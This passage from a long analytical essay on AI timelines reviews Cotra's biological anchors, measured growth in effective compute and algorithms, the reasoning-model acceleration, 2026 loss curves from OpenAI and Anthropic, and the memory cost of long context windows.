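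| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (nine hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (one year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are too low | higher still | 10% |

A further adjustment raised Cotra's lifetime figure from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP, and she reasoned that if that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore ruled out everything below that level and gave less weight to everything from there up to 10²⁷.

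The weights are her own judgement. She put a 10% chance on even the evolution anchor being too low, and thought someone could defend 25% but not 50%. Her reason was that, by her count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

An error in the estimate for the brain also affects the training requirement in two ways, because a larger F means more FLOP for each second of training and more parameters, which need more examples. Cotra estimated that a tenfold change in F shifts the training requirement by about two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's plausible range of four orders of magnitude therefore becomes a range of seven or eight in the training requirement, before including any uncertainty about horizons.

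### From an amount of compute to a date

Added up from the top of the table, the weights pass 50% in the medium-horizon row, so the median of Cotra's distribution is somewhere around 10³⁵ FLOP. Compute cost about a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of that size would have cost about 10¹⁸ dollars. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation at the time, gives a similar figure in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a million trillion dollars, which he notes is far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date therefore depended on how fast effective compute would grow.

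Epoch AI's summary lists the assumptions about growth. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After a rapid build-up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ FLOP, which left twelve orders of magnitude to go, or about 30 years of growth at that rate. Cotra's full calculation, with faster growth at first and slower growth later, gave almost the same answer. She put the chance of transformative AI at 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

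### Estimates that start elsewhere

In "The Direct Approach" (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI asked how much compute a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its work from a human expert's. Their approach doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. If nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of good scientists, the model can do that part of a scientist's job, however it works inside.

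Hoffmann's scaling law can be used to estimate the compute needed to train a model whose text an ideal judge can't easily tell from a human's. The avoidable part of a model's loss equals the average evidence per token that the judge, reading a human text, gains about whether a person or the model wrote it. For Chinchilla this is 0.247 nats. The judge needs a total of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to reach odds of ten to one, which takes about ten tokens. For the judge to need a whole 10,000-token paper to reach those odds, the avoidable loss would have to fall to 0.00023 nats per token. With Hoffmann's original constants, that takes about 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

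Real judges are much less discerning than an ideal one, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, the requirement drops to about 6 × 10³² FLOP. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 lower it further, to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Patel's sceptic estimates that an AI that can write a good scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP, which is well within this range.

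Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound, because a model can do a job well without imitating people perfectly. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the tested range and the training text doesn't run out. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a run of 6 × 10³² FLOP would use about 150 times Villalobos's estimate of the stock of human text.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks AGI could need far less compute than these estimates suggest. In "Foom & Doom" (2025), he argues that language models won't lead to AGI, and that a different design, based on how the human cortex learns, eventually will. He expects this learning algorithm to be fairly simple, and to need very little compute compared with today's training runs once somebody finds it.

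The unadjusted lifetime figure, about 10²⁴ FLOP for 32 years of brain activity, shows how low the requirement could be. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain's exists, training with it would take about a hundredth of the compute used for Grok-3. Cotra's reasons for adding three orders of magnitude still apply, however. Babies start with abilities that evolution gave them, and human inventions usually take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts.

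The estimates range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a span of seventeen orders of magnitude, and Cotra assigns a 10% probability to the requirement being higher still. Today's largest training runs are near the lower end of this range. On these estimates, companies may already have more compute than AGI needs, or they may never be able to afford enough without better algorithms.

### What growth turned out to be

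Nobody can check the requirement itself until someone builds AGI, but six years of data are available on the growth rates. Scott Alexander reviewed them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), with figures that John Crox had compiled from Epoch's data the year before. By his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew about 10.7-fold. (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only 2.5-fold, so the figure of 3.6 may include the faster build-up she expected before then.)

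At 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold they take about 12. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, constant growth would reach the medians of the anchors in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
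| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors are 23 years apart at the slower growth rate and about 12 at the faster one. Faster growth therefore narrows the range of dates, even though the compute requirement is just as uncertain as before.

If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to more than 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is about the median of the lifetime anchor. Grok-3 didn't transform the economy, so that anchor now looks less likely than it did, at least for the kind of network companies use.

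The later dates in the right-hand column depend on compute continuing to grow at a rate it may not sustain. Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly as projects get bigger. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. Investors who might have to risk hundreds of billions of dollars will probably also want to see returns from one increase before paying for the next.

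### The least studied number

According to Alexander, Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well, so in 2020 she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies also training each model for longer. Her largest error by far was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved about threefold a year. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic improvement shortens the wait for twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute from 22 years to 13.

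Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a 2020 OpenAI paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, and nobody can optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

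This argument was reasonable, but it led Cotra to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so there was less room for improvement on that task than at the frontier. If Cotra had used the paper's rate without adjusting it, the wait would have been about 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four years of the error, and the difference between AlexNet and frontier models accounts for about five more.

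She had been open about this. Of the four main parts of her model, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She also called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought her hardware price forecasts were the ones most likely to be knowably mistaken, though they turned out fairly well. A forecaster evidently has to work out which of a model's weak points could change the answer most, not just list them.

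Other forecasters didn't predict the model's inputs any better than Cotra had. A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' predictions for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. By 2023, some of these predictions already looked wrong by Epoch's estimates, although the forecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for nearer dates. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI to 2040.

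The corrected figure is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes three sources that put the gain at about three- to fourfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, counting improvements made after pretraining. This higher estimate measures how fast the compute needed to match existing models' abilities fell, which may not be how fast the frontier advances. If the frontier did advance at that rate from 2023 onward, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2028 at 16-fold a year, and would already have reached it at 60-fold.

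### Two recalculations

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a more detailed model by Tom Davidson. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that companies would reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, and he set the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP. His main addition was that AI can speed up research before it can do all of it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In Alexander's account, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

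Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, which moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, about half of the change, though Alexander attributes the new date to them. The rest came from lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox lowered it because he thought the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he worked upwards from there. He acknowledged that such a figure is hard to ground in data.

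So correcting the growth rates is not enough to make Cotra's method give the right answer. Davidson's version also needed a much lower compute requirement to arrive at 2030, and that requirement came from a guess about what current AI could do rather than from biology. "The right answer" here means the date most forecasters now expect, which could still turn out to be wrong.

### The critics, six years on

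Yudkowsky made the most sweeping objection in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" (2021). He argued that whatever method first produces AGI will use compute so differently from a brain, or from the networks of 2020, that we can learn nothing from the anchors. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving around the level he imagined for GPT-4.

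No new paradigm of the kind he had in mind has arrived. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 visibly changed the trend but did not break from it. Progress since 2020 has mostly followed effective compute, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's guess about a plateau fits the loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but not the faster fall in loss since then or the models' growing abilities.

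Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review, notes that Yudkowsky had offered a fellow blogger even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He expected an early date partly because there are several possible routes to AGI and only one has to work.

His doubts about the anchors are harder to settle. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so a model that uses only the brain and a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same dates. That is a fair defence of the average, but it also means that the worms and the genome added little and that the median depends on the choice of horizon. He adds that this choice hardly matters across twelve orders of magnitude. That was truer when growth looked slow and the answer was decades away. At today's rate, the short and long horizons give 2028 and 2035, and much of the present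 disagreement about AGI is over a gap of that size.

He also thinks the abilities of current AI systems rule out the short-horizon anchor, since they can already do tasks that take people an hour or more and AGI still isn't here. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. She allowed that a model might learn from short examples and then manage long tasks. The success of models trained mostly to predict the next token is, if anything, evidence for the shorter horizons.

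The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that, despite all the biology, Cotra's forecast rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for any anchor. He also mentioned briefly that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on a single paper about image classifiers. He was right that one or two numbers decided the result, but her forecast for algorithms mattered more than the one for hardware prices, which behaved roughly as she expected.

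Karnofsky defended the report differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that training a brain-sized network by trial and error is about the crudest way to build a transformative model, and that by the time a company can afford to do it, somebody may well have found a cheaper way. He therefore treated the estimated date as a soft upper limit.

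This defence has held up fairly well, because the errors in the growth rates were in the direction it implies. But a limit of this kind doesn't show how much earlier AGI might come, and Karnofsky didn't use it only as a limit. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but that he preferred to err on the conservative side, and his own best guesses were similar to Cotra's. The limit also fails if LeCun and Sutton are right that no amount of compute can make present methods work.

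The criticism that has held up best came in 2022 from Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also pointed out that while her distribution for the compute requirement was more than a dozen orders of magnitude wide, she had treated the key growth rates as fixed numbers, which made her range of dates too narrow.

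If she had allowed for effective compute growing anywhere from 2.5- to 10-fold a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken between 12 and 30 years. Even someone certain of the compute requirement would then have had to allow for any date from 2032 to 2050. The model instead gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2030, a year now close to the middle of many forecasts.

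## Whether progress has come from compute, data or ideas

If progress in AI comes mostly from compute, forecasters can extend the trends in chips and spending by a few years, and they should expect progress to slow when spending does. Outsiders can watch these trends because a company that wants ten times as much compute has to order chips, put up buildings and find electricity. If progress comes mostly from ideas, the forecast depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule. Data is somewhere in between, since companies can filter it better and generate more of it, but human writing is finite.

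The strict version of the scaling view is right only if compute drove most past progress. Evidence that ideas drove past progress only partly helps people who think AGI needs new ones. It supports their claim that ideas matter, but it also suggests that researchers find useful ideas fairly often.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed result. In "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which a parameter or a token of training text counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% range of five to 14 months), a gain of 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). They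 also concluded that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

The range of estimates is wide because newer models tend to have better algorithms, more parameters and more text all at once. A statistical fit can therefore attribute more of the progress to one cause and less to another, and still match the data almost as well. "Algorithms" in such a fit also covers everything other than size, including cleaner training text. Since 2023, the leading companies have published little about how large their models are or what they train them on.

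Ablation avoids some of these problems. Researchers take a modern model, undo one improvement, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If they do this for every important improvement and multiply the results, they should get the total that the statistical fits imply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried this in "On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI" (2025), and their result fell far short of that total.

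### Improvements that grow with scale

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale ablations accounted for less than a factor of ten. It estimates from other papers that the improvements it did not test were worth less than another factor of ten, which leaves more than 200-fold of the gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency gain by training models at several sizes. Most improvements saved about the same share of compute at every size, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that processed text one word after another, grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the largest recent models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

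An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 for an old architecture and C^−0.06 for a new one, where C is training compute, and that the two do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. To match the new architecture, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

(C / 10¹⁵)^0.2

The new architecture cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and by a factor of 100 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that adopted it and then scaled up over this range only by buying more chips would see its savings grow from 6-fold to 100-fold without any new ideas. A historian could reasonably credit that increase to the architecture's inventors or to the people who paid for the chips. Because the gain depends on both, there is no natural way to divide it between them.

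Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that if much of algorithmic progress depends on scale, it might be much slower once companies can't keep enlarging their training runs. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, reaching that level takes 2.8 years. With investment stalled and physical compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, it takes 4.8 years if algorithms keep improving as before, but eight if their progress also slows to 1.7-fold a year. In that last case, a forecast that treated the two growth rates as independent would predict AGI too early. Davidson adds that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks to progress at Anthropic, which is some evidence against this worry.

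### Six years of recipes and datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used an experiment to separate the effects of training recipes and data, which the statistical fits combine. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text from the same year. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, at several levels of compute up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

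The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model whose designers had improved several components, including the optimiser, the activation functions and the way the model tracks word order. The earliest training text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and training a separate model to pick out the pages most likely to improve results.

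Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss would have been a poor measure because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Together, these multiply to a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year. Roughly two thirds of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from data. The yearly rate is well below the three- to fourfold that others estimate for larger models. A simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so newer text helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

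At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection holds more text than that, so if Patel and Han kept anywhere near that ratio, the 12-fold gain came from better text rather than more text. This is good evidence that careful data selection accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, at least in small models.

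The experiment with a 290-million-parameter model is much weaker evidence about the leading companies. Grok-3's training run was tens of millions of times as large. Patel and Han think better recipes mainly helped by making such runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory fills up and chips sit idle waiting for data. Much research on architectures has gone into easing these limits, for example by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. A 290-million-parameter model doesn't run into them, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of this research. It also starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, so it leaves out the change that Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth most.

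The figure for data may be too high for large models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page it learns from hurts its performance, while a large model can learn from good text even when a lot of poor text is mixed in. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because the developer then has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than one pass over a bigger, messier collection. The choice of test probably also favours recent data, since the builders of newer collections selected text to improve results on this sort of benchmark.

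Progress through data could speed up or stall. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who notes that many past improvements in training data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. But re-sorting a fixed stock of text can achieve only so much, and if synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of these gains will run out. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text and have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

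### The break of 2024

All of this concerns pretraining, but the largest recent change in the pace of progress came from outside it. The change is clearest in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI assumes that a model's benchmark score is an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

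Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

Little of this progress came from pretraining, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Their base models had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own list puts them at about 129 and 147. With either set of scores, the gap equals at least three years of progress at the old rate, and OpenAI made that gain in eleven months.

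Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an even cleaner comparison. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3, so the base model's loss was identical. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's list, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. DeepSeek reported that R1's extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

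R1 and o3 also use much more compute when they run, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the acceleration can't be credited to ideas alone. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't show which of them mattered most. Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. On the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, progress fitted a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the new method mainly improved what developers were training for.

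The low starting cost suggests that some of the speed-up could be temporary. A company that spends 5% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase it twentyfold without doubling its total spending. Once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

### The loss curves of 2026

While reinforcement learning was raising scores, the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed. In November, Pachocki published a record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the most recent point, an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first (0.156 a year against 0.022).

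Under Hoffmann's scaling law, each further hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by less, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more slowly over time, not faster. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing tenfold a year until 2026, it would have to grow more than ten-million-fold a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast along the same curve. Either OpenAI moved to a better curve, or its earlier growth was unusually slow.

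The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from early 2025. If so, most of the year's fall in loss came after April, and too few models came out after the break to tell whether it was a sudden drop or the start of a new trend.

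A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have made loss appear to fall more slowly in the earlier period than it did. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company increased its vocabulary from roughly 100,000 tokens to 200,000. A larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer tokens, and each token is harder to predict. If the new vocabulary produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.96 in the new units, and the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would be about 0.07 instead of 0.025. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the true break in February 2026 is smaller than it appears, but it is still there, because the models on both sides of it came after the vocabulary change.

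On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The two companies' curves have different shapes, and only the shapes are worth comparing, because the companies measured loss on different text and divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token and the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.80. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would put both losses in the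 same units, but the companies would still need to use the same text.

### Explanations for the fall

AI may have sped up the research. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading companies' code and running many of their experiments, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Better research tools should improve pretraining along with everything else. If AI's help is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly, and perhaps faster as the models improve.

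OpenAI may instead have found a better method of pretraining. If the method's advantage grew with scale, loss would drop steeply as the company applied it to larger and larger runs, then flatten again. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not described how it trained these models. Raschka mentions the possibility that some of the gains in pretraining come from work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. That would fit Ord's objection to testing on code.

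LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a third explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that two years of ordinary human work may have produced results all at once, without research done by AI or a new discovery. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months then passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had enough time to fix its problems, apply everything it had learned, and then scale up in a few overlapping steps on computers it already owned. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

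OpenAI's numbers fit this account quite well. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and the company had reached about 0.76 by late 2026, an average fall of about 0.04 a year. This is almost twice the rate in METR's first segment, but far less than seven times it. The curve looks steep after February 2026 partly because it was so flat before then.

A remark by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also counts against giving AI most of the credit. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If Pachocki still expects these advances, AI probably hadn't produced them by November 2026, though it may have helped in many smaller ways.

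Anthropic's loss curve is the best available check, because nobody has reported a similar two-year failure there. Help from AI should have reached both companies at about the same time, so a clear break in Anthropic's curve would have supported AI help as the explanation for OpenAI's fall. METR describes a weaker break, which is what one would expect if AI help explains part of OpenAI's fall and delayed work explains much of the rest. The next few models should be more informative, because a company's loss should return to a slower decline once it has caught up. If OpenAI's loss is still falling at 0.156 a year by the end of 2027, gw's explanation will have failed.

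Davidson, writing about METR's report on Anthropic, points out that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra research effort behind the faster progress has to conclude that each unit of effort now yields more than it used to. That would also bring AGI closer, although progress would not speed up further progress in the same way.

### Why the capability indices stayed on trend

If a model's loss reflects its intelligence, a sharp break in loss should also appear in its abilities. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a note that finds no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, Techkoll reports. To explain this, they suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses extra output tokens. The balance between these two kinds of improvement has changed over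 time in OpenAI's models, and neither index limits how much a model can write before it answers.

On this account, OpenAI got most of its gains from 2024 to 2025 by teaching models to use long written reasoning, which leaves the loss of the base model unchanged. In 2026 more of the gains came from pretraining. Gains from each source sped up and slowed down, but the total rose at a fairly steady rate. The researchers offer this account as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

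Epoch AI's scores through July 2026 are consistent with it. OpenAI's main reasoning model gained about 11 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later, then about 8 more in the seven months to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The later rate, 13 or 14 points a year, is a little faster but far less than seven times as fast. However, OpenAI's models with the lowest losses came out after July, so these scores don't cover the steepest part of the fall in loss. Ivanov, writing at the end of November, cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models rather than 14, so the index may have begun to speed up too.

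In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used the same index to question the claim that AI is speeding up research. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, by roughly the same factor of two. Two companies each sped up once, about a year apart, and each then led the field for a while, so the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance when it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

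Anthropic's scores fit the pattern. Its best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 22 a year. But the pattern alone isn't enough to establish the cause. METR based its estimate partly on internal records that outsiders haven't seen, and Anthropic had been selling reasoning models since February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster. nostalgebraist's explanation holds only if Anthropic scaled up that training late, which is plausible but so far undocumented.

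Milestone dates depend a good deal on which of these explanations is right. A one-time gain brings every later milestone some months earlier, but progress returns to its underlying rate once companies have used up the gain. A gain that comes from AI doing research should keep growing as AI improves. The two would look much the same for the first year.

### Breakthrough or increment

Both sides can claim reasoning training as their own, and there is something to be said for each.

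Reasoning models combined reinforcement learning and written steps, both known by 2022, and still used the same transformer. Other companies also caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, with a small budget and without access to OpenAI's methods. Since several teams could apply the idea within months, it was probably not hard to find.

But the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 did not predict it. Extending the trend in non-reasoning models from early 2024 would have put the ECI at about 140 by mid-2026, but the actual score passed 162.

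One way to judge the size of the change is to estimate how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI and had about ten times the pretraining compute, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. At that rate, the 18-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have required about a 40-fold increase in pretraining compute. This estimate is very rough and probably too low, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of other improvements, and GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model from the same spring, scored just as well.

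A factor of 40 would be very large for a single change, but companies increase their training compute by about that much every two or three years. By this measure, reasoning training brought forward gains that scaling would have produced a few years later. However, the measure is an average over many benchmarks, and it may hide tasks that no amount of further pretraining would have made possible. Long proofs are a likely example, because a model that has to answer immediately can't work through the intermediate steps first.

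A forecast depends more on how often such changes come and how long they take to spread than on how they are labelled. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, reasoning training changed the pace of progress at a second leading company about a year after its first release. For anyone who thinks AGI needs one more idea of this kind, that year comes on top of the nearly three that reasoning took to become a product. This history is a much weaker guide to the ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind, which he expects to be far harder to find.

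## Context length, memory and learning on the job

Reasoning training taught models to do much more within a single session, but their parameters are fixed, so they keep nothing from it afterwards. An employee, by contrast, gets better at the job over months. One of the main disputes about what AGI requires is whether it needs this kind of lasting improvement from experience, which researchers call continual learning. The answer affects how much compute AGI would need, because one workaround is to keep everything the model has seen in its context window, and long windows take a lot of compute.

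### What a long context costs

An attention head turns each token into a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To process a new token, the head multiplies that token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

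The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the computer stores them instead of recalculating them. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose an employee hears or reads 150 words a minute throughout a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. Now take a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and every key or value is a list of 128 numbers that take up two bytes each. Counting both the key and the value, each token needs

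2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes. The whole year needs 7.9 terabytes, although the text itself would fit in about 100 megabytes.

The next table shows how much memory and computation this model needs at different context lengths. The chip is Nvidia's B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory. The last column compares the computation attention needs for one new token with the computation needed to run the model's 70 billion parameters.

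| Tokens in context | Working time covered | Size of cache | Chips needed to hold it | Attention work relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 11 hours | 43 GB | 1 | 2.5 times |
| 1 million | 2 weeks | 328 GB | 2 | 19 times |
| 10 million | 5 months | 3.3 TB | 18 | 190 times |
| 24 million | 1 year | 7.9 TB | 41 | 450 times |

By early 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered context windows of a million tokens, and Meta had advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. The full year would fill a million-token window 24 times.

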